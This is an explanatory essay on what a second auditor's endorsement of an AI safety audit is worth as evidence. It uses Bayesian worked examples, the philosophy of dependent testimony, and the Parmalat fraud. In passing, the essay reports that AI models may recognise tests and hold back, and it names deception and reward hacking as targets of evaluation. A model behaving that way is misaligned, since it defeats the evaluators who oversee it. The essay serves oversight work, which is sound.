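# Independent verification of AI safety audits: what a second auditor's endorsement is worth as evidence

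## What a second auditor can do with a first auditor's report

In independent verification of an AI safety audit, one organisation checks what another has found out about an AI system or the company that builds it. For example, before releasing a new model, a developer might hire a testing firm to find out whether the model can break into computer networks on its own. The firm sets the model 50 intrusion tasks on a simulated corporate network. The developer's safety policy is to treat a model as dangerous if it solves 20 or more. This one solves 6, the firm concludes that the model lacks the capability, and the developer publishes the firm's report. A week later, a respected research institute posts two sentences on its website saying that it agrees.

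An insurer or a hospital manager who has to decide whether to trust the model now has two documents from two organisations. Are they two pieces of evidence, or one? That depends on what the institute did before it posted, and two sentences of agreement do not reveal it. If the institute would have agreed just as readily had the firm made a serious mistake, its agreement is no sign that the firm made none. (The likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false, turns this thought into arithmetic.)

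Here, the first auditor is the testing firm and the second auditor is the institute. The underlying work is everything the first auditor's report is based on, including tests, data, logs, interviews and calculations. In some AI cases, the developer does the first assessment itself, so the developer is the first auditor.

### What an AI safety audit examines

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) points out that the word "audit" has been used for many disparate kinds of evaluation. Some of those evaluators have no access to the inside of the system they judge. For the companies with the most capable models, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter kind of audit, in which outsiders with deep, secure access to information that is not public verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices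 against relevant standards.

Much of the work is testing models. Evaluators give the system questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains, either to measure what it can do (in hacking or biology, for instance) or to find bad behaviour such as lying. Auditors may also examine safeguards, which are meant to keep a capable model from helping criminals, and the company itself: how well it protects the model from theft, who decides that a release is safe, and what its staff do with unreleased models. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover the whole organisation because a model can do harm even when it is used only inside the company.

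A member of the public can check very little of this. Companies rightly withhold details of how someone might misuse a model to make a biological weapon, because those details would help someone do it. Some systems run only inside the company. According to NPR, system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, often give little detail on how the developers reached a result. Brundage and colleagues write that when a developer gives outsiders access, it usually does so under a private contract and has substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of the work. Readers cannot tell whether anyone softened a negative finding before publication.

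The insurer depends on the first auditor, much as investors depend on the accountants who see a company's books. The insurer would like the second auditor to check what outsiders cannot, but the second auditor may have seen only the public report.

### Four levels of examination

If the testing firm was wrong and the model can break into networks, what would the institute have had to do to notice?

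The least the institute could do is give a bare endorsement, agreeing with the report without examining its argument or the underlying work. This would not catch any errors, even a misprint. The institute might still have its own reasons for agreeing. Perhaps its staff have used the model for months without seeing it show the capability in question. Those months of use would then be the evidence, and the institute would have to describe them before anyone could weigh them.

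In a report review, the institute checks the report's reasoning and stated evidence but does not open the files behind it. It might find that the firm's own table of results adds up to 26 solved tasks, not 6. It might notice that the firm tested the model without the coding tools that customers will have, so the tests don't fully support the conclusion. It can also consider limits that the first auditor disclosed. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days to test the Astra model before release, but that it got four. According to AEF-1, the voluntary standard SecureBio was reporting against, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more, as NPR reported. A careful reviewer would ask how much reassurance four days of testing can provide.

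Reviewing a report cannot reveal errors that left no trace in the text. If the firm's software miscounted the successes, the report's argument can be sound and still rest on a wrong number.

The institute needs a file review for that, in which it examines the first auditor's records: the transcripts of all 50 attempts, the scoring script, the settings and any runs the firm abandoned. It might discover that in 30 of the 44 failures the simulated network crashed before the model had done anything, and that the script scored every crash as a failure. The 6 successes would then come from 20 usable attempts, a success rate of 30% rather than the 12% the report implied. If the tasks are treated as a random sample, a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 15% to 52%. That range includes the policy's threshold of 40%, so the test can't establish whether the model is above or below it. Or the transcripts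 might show the model refusing to try. A refusal is evidence that a safeguard works, but the model may still have the skill and use it for someone who gets around the safeguard.

In November 2026, OpenAI began setting up something close to a file review, with itself as the first auditor. Transluce, a research nonprofit, will spend six weeks on site reviewing the scope and quality of OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (gaming the way a task is scored), according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists three more outside groups, Apollo Research, METR and Goodfire. The assessors may see model checkpoints, source code, evaluation data and technical documentation, and may talk to the staff responsible, depending on what each evaluation needs, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety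 agreement with four firms*.

A file review depends on records that someone else keeps. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people beyond the pre-approved list. The problem isn't limited to OpenAI, since colleagues' complaints about a test seldom appear in the documentation. If the testing firm in the example ran a second batch of tasks, got a worse result and kept no record, its files will look fine. They will also look fine if the firm carried out a badly designed test exactly as planned, unless the reviewer questions the design.

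The second auditor may also be unable to show readers the evidence it saw. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces the terms that Apollo Research has published for its own assessment. Under these terms, OpenAI may request the redaction of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions, which is useful, but the public still has to take the second auditor's word instead of the first's.

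Re-performance means repeating some or all of the first auditor's tests, or running new tests of the same claim. If the institute runs the firm's 50 tasks through the firm's own software, it can catch a mistake in the original run or a fluke result, but it will repeat any flaw in the tasks or the scoring. If it writes new tasks and uses its own tools, it may learn that the firm gave the model ten minutes per task when the model needed two hours. This is expensive. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, and OpenAI has promised them records to read, along with tools and computing power for independent testing.

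Even then, both auditors can make a common error because they share data, methods, assumptions or tools. The developer may have given both a version of the model that differs from the one it later releases. Or the model may recognise that it is being tested and hold back, and if it did so for the firm, it may well do so for the institute. Evaluators already worry about this. NPR quotes an open statement by the OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam that models are becoming so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in situations where they believe nobody is watching or controlling them. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure test results mean much outside the specific settings of the test. A second test in much the same setting therefore adds little evidence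 about how the model behaves elsewhere.

Each of the four levels costs more than the one below it and brings the auditor closer to the model, but a higher level does not necessarily include the lower ones. An institute that runs its own 50 tasks and never opens the firm's files will not learn that the firm left out a batch of results. If its answer differs from the firm's, it will not know why. Real engagements also mix the levels. An auditor might read the whole report, open the files for one chapter and repeat five of the 50 tasks. A single sentence of agreement at the end would then cover work of very different depth.

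### Agreeing with what?

"We agree with the audit" could mean at least three things. The institute may be endorsing the conclusion (this model cannot break into networks), the report's reasoning (the results, if accurate, support that conclusion), or the first auditor's competence (this firm knows how to test models). Any of these can easily hold without the others. A firm can reach a true conclusion by a bad argument, a good argument can rest on a faulty count, and a competent firm can sometimes do a poor audit.

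Each object of endorsement requires a different examination. An institute that has read only the report can endorse its reasoning but not its conclusion, because the conclusion also depends on the results being accurate, and the institute has no independent grounds for thinking they are. Endorsing the firm's competence would mean examining its staff, methods and record on other jobs, which the institute could do thoroughly without learning anything about this model.

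Other industries have institutions for the last of these. Accreditation is a formal statement that an assessing body is competent, impartial and consistent. Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation programme for AI auditors, and above it an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke a firm's standing. That might well raise the general quality of audits, but an accredited firm can still make a counting error in a particular audit.

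What looks like an endorsement of competence is sometimes not one. The International Capital Market Association (ICMA) publishes a list of about fifty firms that review green bonds, which raise money for environmental projects. The firms have confirmed that they follow ICMA's guidelines, but ICMA states in a note beneath the list that it has not investigated whether they do and does not endorse any of them. A hurried investor could easily miss the note.

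### First, second and third parties

The usual terms for types of assessor come from product testing and certification. ISO/IEC 17000, *Conformity assessment* (2020), classifies assessments by the assessor's relation to the thing assessed. A first-party assessor is the organisation that provides the thing, or is itself the thing being assessed. A second-party assessor has a user's interest in it, as a customer does. A third-party assessor is independent of the provider and has no user interest. An outside body that acts on the provider's behalf and under its control still counts as a first-party assessor.

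By these definitions, the testing firm in the example is a third party if it is truly independent of the developer and a first party if the developer controls what it does, but never a second party. Writers on AI often use these terms differently. In *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a second-party audit is one by a contractor of the developer, so the same firm would be a second party because the developer hired it. Only bodies with no contractual tie count as third parties. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) applies the same scheme to the independent auditors that large online platforms must pay under the EU's Digital Services Act. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) is closer to ISO/IEC. Its second party is the other side of a contract, such as a government agency buying software, or someone that side hires. ISO/IEC gives consumer-protection regulators as an example of second parties,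 while *Addressing the regulatory gap* counts regulators as third parties.

"Second-party" has another meaning in the green bond market, where a "Second Party Opinion" comes from an institution with environmental or social expertise that is independent of the bond's issuer, according to ICMA's *Guidelines for Green, Social, Sustainability and Sustainability-Linked Bonds External Reviews* (2022). A newcomer might also reasonably take "second-party assurance" to mean assurance from a second auditor. The phrase could therefore refer to a customer's check on a supplier, a paid contractor's audit, an independent opinion on a bond, or one auditor's endorsement of another. ISO/IEC 17000 doesn't settle the matter, because it has names for the statements issued by first parties (declaration) and third parties (certification) but not for those issued by second parties.

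It is safer to ask who paid the assessor, who controls its work and what else it sells than to rely on labels such as "third party". In September 2026 Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with employee-like access. NPR pointed out that Accenture already had a separate business relationship with Anthropic, to promote Anthropic's AI tools to other companies. ISO/IEC 17000 lists a product's promoters as an example of first parties, so a strict reader could dispute whether Accenture is a third party here. The labels also don't show how thorough the checking was, because a developer can carefully re-perform its own tests while a fully independent third party issues only a bare endorsement.

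### Reasonable and limited assurance

Accountants have another pair of terms, for how sure an auditor claims to be, and IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the international standard for assurance work other than audits and reviews of past financial information, defines both. For reasonable assurance the auditor does enough work to bring the risk of a wrong conclusion down to an acceptably low level, and then gives a positive opinion, such as "the reported results are accurate in all material respects". For limited assurance the auditor does less, accepts a higher risk, and reports only whether anything came to its attention to suggest that the results are materially wrong. (Brundage and colleagues propose a scale made for AI, the four AI Assurance Levels.)

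A second auditor could offer either kind of assurance on a first auditor's results if it had gathered enough evidence about them. An institute that spent three weeks in the firm's files can credibly offer limited assurance by writing "We found nothing wrong," but one that read only a press release could truthfully write the same words.

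## How much a second opinion adds when it depends on the first

Suppose the insurer knows roughly how often testing firms are wrong, and trusts the firm's report accordingly. To calculate how much more it should trust the report when the institute agrees, it needs to know how often the institute agrees when the firm is right and how often it agrees when the firm is wrong.

### The rule

Let H be the claim that the system is sound, which here means it lacks the dangerous capability. X is the first auditor and Y is the second. Before either reports, the insurer assigns some odds to H. Odds of 4:1 mean four sound systems for every unsound one, a probability of 80%.

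Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, tells the insurer to multiply those odds by a likelihood ratio. For X's approval the ratio is

P(X approves | H) / P(X approves | not H)

where P stands for probability and the vertical bar means "given". If Y approves too, the insurer needs the probability of a double approval. For a sound system, this is the probability that X approves multiplied by the probability that Y approves once X has:

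P(both approve | H) = P(X approves | H) × P(Y approves | X approves, H)

The same line with "not H" in place of H covers unsound systems. Dividing the first line by the second gives two factors. One is the ratio for X, which the insurer has already used. The other is what Y adds:

P(Y approves | X approves, H) / P(Y approves | X approves, not H)

The top number is the share of X's correct approvals that Y would endorse, and the bottom number is the share of X's mistaken approvals that Y would endorse.

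Neither number is Y's overall accuracy. An institute with an excellent record can still pass most of the firm's mistakes, because those mistakes have already got past one competent auditor. The bottom number usually matters more, because competent auditors approve most sound systems, so the top number tends to be close to 1, while the bottom one can be almost anywhere between 0 and 1.

Two auditors, X and Y, are conditionally independent if, given whether the system is sound, X's verdict does not change the probability of Y's. "X approves" then drops out of the formula, and the insurer needs only Y's ordinary error rates. Conditionally independent auditors may still agree most of the time. The philosopher Zach Barnett points out in *Belief Dependence* (2019) that if two people each answer yes-or-no questions correctly five times in six, they must agree at least two times in three, because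 both are usually right. Frequent agreement therefore does not show that one auditor is copying the other, and the insurer should instead ask how often both are wrong about the same system.

### Five second auditors

In a fictitious example, 8,000 of 10,000 AI systems are sound and 2,000 are not, so the prior odds that a system is sound are 4:1. The testing firm approves 95% of the sound systems (7,600) and 20% of the unsound ones (400). Its approval therefore raises the odds to 7,600:400, or 19:1, a probability of 95%. The insurer still has to worry about the 400 mistaken approvals. A second auditor helps to the extent that it rejects those 400 systems without rejecting many of the 7,600 sound ones.

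An automatic endorser agrees with whatever the firm publishes, so it passes all 7,600 correct approvals and all 400 mistaken ones. The likelihood ratio is 1, and the probability that an approval is correct stays at 95%.

A report reviewer objects needlessly to 5% of the correct approvals and accepts the other 7,220. Suppose that 30% of the mistaken approvals, or 120, have a flaw that shows in the report, and that the reviewer catches 80% of these. That removes 96 mistaken approvals and leaves 304, or 76% of the original 400. The ratio is 0.95/0.76 = 1.25, which raises the odds to 23.75:1 and the probability to 96.0%. Better reading would not help much, because most of the firm's mistakes don't show in the report. Even a perfect reviewer, who caught all 120 visible flaws and never objected to a sound system, would raise the insurer's probability only to 96.4%.

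An independent re-performer runs its own tests with its own tools. It is as accurate as the firm, and its errors are independent of the firm's. It endorses 95% of the firm's correct approvals and 20% of the mistaken ones, leaving 7,220 correct approvals and 80 mistaken ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.20 = 4.75, so the odds that an endorsed approval is correct rise to about 90:1, a probability of 98.9%.

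The fourth auditor also repeats the tests, but in half of the firm's 400 mistaken approvals, the same bad data mislead both the firm and this auditor. It passes all 200 of those and, at its usual 20% error rate, 40 of the other 200. That is 240 out of 400, so the ratio is 0.95/0.60 = 1.58 and the probability is 96.8%. The insurer has paid for a second full set of tests and still has three times as many mistaken approvals as it would have with the independent re-performer. The figure of one half is arbitrary, but people do make some of the same errors even when they work separately, as John Knight and Nancy Leveson found in an experiment with independently written computer programs.

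The fifth auditor never sees the report or the tests, but it has dealt with many testing firms and has a fair idea which ones are careful. Suppose 80% of firms are careful and approve 10% of unsound systems, while 20% are careless and approve 60%. On average, firms then approve 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60% = 20% of unsound systems, the rate the insurer has assumed so far. Both kinds of firm approve 95% of sound systems. The fifth auditor endorses 90% of reports from careful firms and 30% of reports from careless ones.

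Careful and careless firms are equally good at recognising sound systems, so 80% of the correct approvals come from careful firms. The judge endorses 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78 of them. But careless firms, a fifth of the total, produce 240 of the 400 mistaken approvals, or 60%, and the judge endorses 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.54 of the mistaken ones. An endorsement therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.78/0.54 = 1.44, which raises the odds that the approval is correct to 27.4:1, a probability of 96.5%.

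This gain exists only because the insurer does not know whether the firm is careful or careless, and the judge's endorsement helps it tell which. If the insurer already knew the firm was careful, the firm's report alone would bring the odds to 4 × 0.95/0.10 = 38:1, or 97.4%. The judge's endorsement would then add nothing, because the judge endorses 90% of a careful firm's approvals whether they are right or wrong, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.9 = 1. If the insurer knew the firm was careless, the report alone would bring the odds to 6.3:1, or 86.4%, and the endorsement would again add nothing, with a ratio of 0.3/0.3 = 1.

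| Second auditor | Share of correct approvals it passes | Share of mistaken approvals it passes | Ratio | Probability of H if it approves | Probability of H if it declines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic endorser | 100% | 100% | 1 | 95.0% | never declines |
| Report reviewer | 95% | 76% | 1.25 | 96.0% | 79.8% |
| Independent re-performer | 95% | 20% | 4.75 | 98.9% | 54.3% |
| Re-performer fooled by the same data | 95% | 60% | 1.58 | 96.8% | 70.4% |
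| Judge of auditors | 78% | 54% | 1.44 | 96.5% | 90.1% |

The probabilities after approval are all close to 100%, so the remaining risk is easier to compare. After the firm's report alone, 1 approved system in 20 is unsound. This falls to about 1 in 25 after the reviewer's approval and about 1 in 91 after the independent re-performer's.

The ranking depends on the numbers. Someone who never opened the report adds more than someone who read it carefully because we assumed that only 30% of the flaws show in the text. If the firm published enough detail for 60% of them to show, the reviewer's ratio would be 0.95/0.52 = 1.83 and the probability 97.2%, higher than for either the judge or the re-performer with the shared data. A developer that publishes a report with little detail therefore limits how much any outside reader's agreement can add.

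The last column matters because second auditors who have doubts can keep quiet. If the independent re-performer declines to approve, the insurer's confidence should fall from 95% to just over 50%, but it will stay at 95% if the insurer never hears about the refusal.

### Whether a follower's agreement counts

Philosophers have argued in other terms about the automatic endorser and the judge of auditors. Ludwig Wittgenstein, in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), compares a bad kind of checking to buying several copies of the same newspaper to confirm a headline. Hauptli's *Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations* presents the comparison alongside the principle behind it, that "justification consists in appealing to something independent". A second copy could show that the first was not a forgery, but it doesn't help establish whether the reporter got the story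 right.

Alvin Goldman works this idea out with probabilities in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The followers are as reliable as the guru because they hold the same opinions, but someone who already knows the guru's view learns nothing from theirs. Similarly, the automatic endorser would have as good a record as the firm, approving 95% of sound systems and 20% of unsound ones, but an insurer that already knew the firm's verdict would learn nothing from its endorsement.

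Goldman's argument also covers followers who sometimes disagree. A follower might agree with the guru 80% of the time, or 40%. If the rate is the same whether the guru is right or wrong, Goldman calls the follower a "non-discriminating reflector", and the follower's agreement still adds nothing. In Barnett's example, a student in a logic exam rolls a die and copies his neighbour's answer unless he rolls a six, in which case he writes the opposite. Nobody can predict his answer with certainty, and he is right more often than not, but anyone who has seen the neighbour's answer learns from his only whether he rolled a six. Likewise, if an institute turns down one request in six because its staff are busy, those refusals do not make its endorsements more credible.

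Goldman says Y's agreement with X counts as further evidence only if the reader has grounds for thinking that Y is more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong. He describes two ways this can happen. Y may reach the belief without relying on X, for example through a separate experiment, as the independent re-performer does. Or Y may start from X's reasons, look for objections that X never considered, and agree only after answering them. The report reviewer attempts this using only what the report contains.

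Often the insurer will not know how the institute came to agree. Goldman reports the philosopher John Pollock's suggestion that people may presume independence until they have evidence against it, since they may treat factors they know nothing about as irrelevant. Goldman rejects this as a general rule because people who work in the same field very often have common influences, even if neither has directly influenced the other. Goldman's caution seems right for AI audits, because the developer often decides what both auditors can see.

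David Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, argues that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that his formal proof rests on an illegitimate assumption. Alves and Posselt explain the objection in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, a Portuguese-language survey of the dispute. Goldman treats the probabilities as fixed, but they measure how confident it is rational for the novice to be, and learning that Y defers to X may give the novice new reason to trust X. In Coady's example, sensible people believe a weather forecaster because they know the forecaster's record. They may be poor at predicting weather but good at judging who can predict it, an ability Coady calls meta-expertise.

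The judge of auditors is an example of Coady's follower. It defers to the firm and has no evidence of its own about the system, yet its endorsement raises the insurer's confidence from 95% to 96.5%. Coady is therefore right that someone who merely follows can add something. His example is still consistent with the formula, because once the probabilities include the insurer's uncertainty about the firm, the judge is more likely to endorse a correct approval (78%) than a mistaken one (54%), as Goldman requires. The judge looks like a non-discriminating reflector only to someone who already knows how good the firm is, and its endorsement is worthless to that person. Coady's reply does not show that an automatic endorser adds anything, because an institute that would back any testing firm shows no meta-expertise by backing this one.

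Alexandra (2014), in a critical notice of Coady's book *What to Believe Now*, finds the appeal to meta-expertise persuasive and applies it to climate change. He argues that even if most climate scientists who accept that humans are warming the planet were relying on a few colleagues, they know the field well enough to judge which colleagues to rely on, so a layperson should give weight to their choice. That seems fair, but there is a limit to how much such endorsements can add. If a second judge of auditors, with the same error rates but separate knowledge of testing firms, also endorses the report, the probability rises from 96.5% to 97.1%. A hundred more such judges could not raise it above 97.4%, which is the probability when the firm is certain to be careful, because careful firms also make mistakes. A single auditor who independently repeats the work raises the insurer's probability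 to 98.9%.

The hundred judges would add even less evidence if they had learned about the firm from one another. Coady uses information cascades, a topic in economics, to explain what he thinks is true in Goldman's principle. In a cascade, people follow the choices of those before them and set aside what they know themselves. If the first institute knows the firm well and the next five endorse the report because the first one did, the insurer has only one independent judgement of the firm's quality.

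The value of a copied opinion also depends on what the onlooker already knows. In one version of Barnett's logic exam, a student, Chad, checks whether his neighbour Beth is good at logic before copying her answer. If an onlooker doesn't know how the check turned out, the matching answers are informative, because they suggest that Chad judged Beth reliable. If the onlooker already knows that Chad trusts Beth, the copying adds nothing. His trust in her would have been just as informative if he had missed the exam. Similarly, if an institute publicly recommended the testing firm last year, its endorsement of this year's report without reading it gives the insurer no new evidence.

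Jennifer Lackey (2013) objects to Goldman's position on different grounds. As Barnett presents her argument, she distinguishes followers who simply parrot a source from those who depend on it autonomously, which means they assess its reliability, stay alert for contrary evidence and compare its claim with what they already believe. Lackey holds that an autonomous follower's agreement adds support even when her belief depends completely on the source. Alves and Posselt illustrate this with three food analysts. Two test a pizza that may have poisoned someone with coeliac disease, and they disagree about whether it contains gluten. The third has not tested it, but she listens to both explanations and sides with the analyst who found gluten, whom she knows and trusts. By asserting without qualification that the pizza contains gluten, she also takes responsibility for the claim and invites others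 to hold her to it.

Lackey agrees that the automatic endorser adds nothing. Her explanation is that it is irrational, because it would defer just as readily to a hopeless auditor, and so it is not the auditor's equal. Barnett replies that this works only if being someone's equal means being equally rational. If it means being equally accurate, the automatic endorser is always the equal of the auditor it repeats. An insurer choosing by track record is judging accuracy, so it needs the idea of dependence to explain why the automatic endorser adds nothing.

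The judge of auditors is autonomous by Lackey's standard, at least in assessing the source, and it adds something. But an example from Barnett shows that autonomy is not enough. Suppose millions of people know how to tell a chicken's sex from the way it struts. The method is right 90% of the time, and none of them ever misapplies it. They look at a chicken and all say it is male. Each of them has reasoned well, and they may have discovered the method separately. Yet their verdicts together support the conclusion no better than one would, because anyone who knew they were using the same method could have predicted that they would agree. Two auditors who run the same flawed benchmark in the same way are in this position, even if both are diligent and have never spoken to each other.

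Careful thought by the second auditor matters only if it could have changed the answer. Barnett supposes that Chad double-checks the answers he copies. The double-checking is worth nothing to an onlooker if Chad never changes an answer, but it is worth a good deal if he corrects half of the mistakes. In the invented example, a second auditor that stopped half of the firm's mistaken approvals and never rejected a correct one would have a ratio of 1/0.5 = 2 and would raise the probability from 95% to 97.4%. To learn which kind of double-checker the institute is, the insurer could ask how often it has refused to endorse a report after finding something wrong.

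### Agreement between sources of unknown reliability

So far we have assumed that the insurer knows roughly how accurate the two auditors are. In a new field it may have very little idea. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), model this by supposing that a source is either reliable and reports the truth, or unreliable and says yes with some fixed probability whatever the truth is. The person reading the source's report doesn't know which kind of source it is.

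Suppose that H starts at even odds, that each source has a 50% chance of being reliable, and that a reliable source is always right while an unreliable one says yes half the time. A source says yes with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 if H is true and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 if it is false, so the first yes multiplies the odds by 3. A second yes from a separate source multiplies them by 3 again, giving 9:1. The agreement also raises each source's chance of being reliable from 50% to 60%, because two sources are more likely to agree if both are tracking the truth than if one is guessing.

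If the same source says yes twice, and would guess afresh each time if unreliable, the odds reach only 5:1, since a doubt about the source applies to both answers. Bovens and Hartmann show that two yeses from the same source can nevertheless be stronger evidence than yeses from two separate sources. Suppose sources have only a 20% chance of being reliable, and unreliable ones say yes only 20% of the time. Two separate sources saying yes then give odds of about 5:1, while one source saying yes twice gives 7.25:1. An unreliable source of this kind rarely says yes twice in a row, so a second yes is strong evidence that the source is reliable.

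This result depends on the unreliable source making a fresh guess each time, and bad auditors seldom work that way, so it doesn't show that a testing firm's second approval of its own work is good evidence. A faulty scoring script, for example, gives the same wrong answer on every run. If unreliable auditors approve everything they see, a second approval from the same auditor adds nothing, but approval from a separate auditor would still double the odds if reliable and unreliable auditors are equally common.

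Bovens and Hartmann's approach is most useful when auditors report something specific. Two institutes that both say "safe" may each just be easy to satisfy. But if both independently find that the model solves the same 6 of 50 tasks, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence, and the insurer can be more confident that both ran the tests competently. The tasks themselves could still be flawed.

### What an endorser has at stake

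An institute Y that endorses a report may risk its reputation or a lawsuit. That risk affects the endorsement's value as evidence only by changing how often Y endorses sound and unsound reports, because the formula has no term for what Y stands to lose. Readers may feel that the risk itself makes the endorsement more credible, and Lackey's point about responsibility has some of the same appeal.

Suppose a court makes the automatic endorser liable for its endorsements. If, out of caution, it signs only seven reports in ten but still doesn't read them, its ratio is 0.7/0.7, which is still 1. If it reads the reports as carefully as the reviewer does, the ratio becomes 1.25. If it pays for independent tests, the ratio could be 4.75. The liability is the same in each case, so the value of the endorsement depends on how the endorser responds. An endorser might also treat occasional lawsuits as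 a business expense, raise its fee and change nothing else.

Having something to lose improves a second auditor's endorsement only if the auditor has some way to tell good reports from bad ones. The auditor must also expect that a bad endorsement would be discovered and would harm it more than refusing to sign. These conditions don't always hold. For instance, an adviser on the safety case for Britain's Nimrod aircraft signed off reports it had not read.

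Alexandra's discussion of rumours suggests when reputation helps keep reports accurate. Coady argues that a rumour generally becomes more credible as it spreads, because people are less likely to pass on what they find implausible. Alexandra objects that people judge plausibility partly by beliefs they already share, so a false rumour that fits those beliefs can spread easily. Workplace rumours are a partial exception, and he cites research showing that they tend to be accurate and become more accurate as they circulate. Workplace news often affects people's own interests, several people are likely to know something relevant, and in a small, stable group anyone who keeps getting things wrong becomes known for it.

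Endorsers of AI safety reports may work under much less favourable conditions. If a model has a dangerous capability that nobody triggers for two years, an institute that wrongly endorsed its safety report will face no consequences in that time. If the whole field shares a mistaken assumption about how to test such models, a report based on that assumption will seem plausible to every endorser, including those who would suffer badly from being wrong.

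Financial interests can also push an expert towards approval. Goldman gives the example of an expert witness who is regularly hired by the defence and needs to perform well in this trial to get work in the next. He also cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may choose to fund studies of the drugs they expect to do well, so bias is not the only possible explanation. Still, the gap is large enough to justify checking who pays the second auditor.

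Suppose the report reviewer is as skilled as before but wants more work from the developer, so it endorses half of the reports it would otherwise have objected to. It now endorses 97.5% of the correct approvals and 88% of the mistaken ones. The ratio drops from 1.25 to 1.11, and the probability that an endorsed approval is correct drops from 96.0% to 95.5%, only half a percentage point above what the insurer had from the firm alone.

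## Parmalat and the rules for auditors who rely on other auditors

Accountants often have to rely on other auditors' work. A large company may own hundreds of subsidiaries in dozens of countries, and often no single firm audits them all. The parent company still publishes one set of accounts for the whole group, and one firm, the group auditor, gives an opinion on it. When another firm has audited a subsidiary, the group auditor is the second auditor of that subsidiary and must decide how much of the first firm's work to accept without checking it.

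Parmalat, an Italian dairy company, collapsed in December 2003. Its group auditor had relied on another firm's audit of a subsidiary that claimed to have almost €4 billion in an account at an American bank, but the account did not exist.

### The missing account

By the end of 2002, Parmalat was a group of more than 200 companies in about 50 countries and had been hiding losses behind invented assets for years. Grant Thornton's Italian firm was its main auditor until 1999, when an Italian law limiting auditors to nine years with the same company forced a change. A new auditor might well have noticed what the old one had missed or ignored.

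*Financial Scandals and the Role of Private Enforcement* (Ferrarini and Giudici, 2005) describes how the old auditors allegedly got around this. Two Grant Thornton partners, Maurizio Bianchi and Lorenzo Penca, knew about the fraud and worried that their successor would discover it, so they suggested setting up a Cayman Islands company, Bonlat, to hold the fictitious assets. Deloitte's Italian firm would take over the group's audit, but Grant Thornton would keep auditing Bonlat.

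The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued Parmalat for selling bonds to American investors on the basis of false accounts. According to the SEC's *First Amended Complaint*, Parmalat moved about €1.5 billion of nonexistent assets into Bonlat when it created the company. Bonlat's worthless assets had grown to about $7 billion by the end of 2002. Fausto Tonna, Parmalat's former finance chief, admitted that Bonlat's assets were entirely invented.

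The largest invention was the account at Bank of America in New York, which supposedly held €3.95 billion in cash and securities at the end of 2002, about two-fifths of the group's reported assets of roughly €10 billion. Bonlat's auditors relied on a letter that appeared to come from the bank when they certified its 2002 accounts, but the letter was forged, according to the SEC. Deloitte audited the group accounts, which included Bonlat's figures.

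Parmalat's administrator, Enrico Bondi, alleged that someone in its finance department forged a letter confirming money the company claimed to have, and that Grant Thornton's Italian firm accepted the letter directly from Parmalat. A federal judge in New York summarised these allegations in *Bondi v. Grant Thornton International* (Kaplan, 2009). If they are true, the auditor's only evidence for the money came from Parmalat itself.

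An auditor can avoid this by writing to the bank at an address it has found independently and asking the bank to reply directly to the auditor, so that the client can't replace the reply. Grant Thornton eventually asked the bank after Consob, the Italian market regulator, told it to investigate. It sent its request on 17 December 2003, and the bank answered the same day that it had no account in Bonlat's name, according to *Will Parmalat become the Enron of Europe?* The forged letter was dated 6 March 2003, so a direct request that spring could have exposed the fraud nine months earlier. Investors who sued claimed that Grant Thornton had failed at least eight times to send requests for confirmation to third parties when auditing Parmalat's subsidiaries, according to The Independent's *'Immense chasm of debts' at Parmalat travel firm*.

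### What Deloitte could have noticed

Someone reading only the published accounts could have become suspicious. In December 2002, an analyst at the investment bank Merrill Lynch asked why Parmalat kept borrowing when its reported cash was growing. The analyst estimated that the company paid about 0.9 percentage points more on its debt than it earned on its cash, and advised clients to sell. This was a good report review because it found something that did not make sense, but it could not establish that the cash was missing. Analysts elsewhere thought Parmalat might have tax reasons for holding so much cash and debt at once.

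Deloitte could have checked Grant Thornton's files for a request to the bank and a reply sent directly to Grant Thornton. Ferrarini and Giudici write that it seems clear Deloitte never asked Grant Thornton how it had checked that the money existed. A file review might still have failed, because if Grant Thornton's partners were helping to conceal the fraud, as prosecutors believed, they could have put forged correspondence in the files. A letter from Deloitte to the bank would have worked whether Grant Thornton was honest, careless or corrupt.

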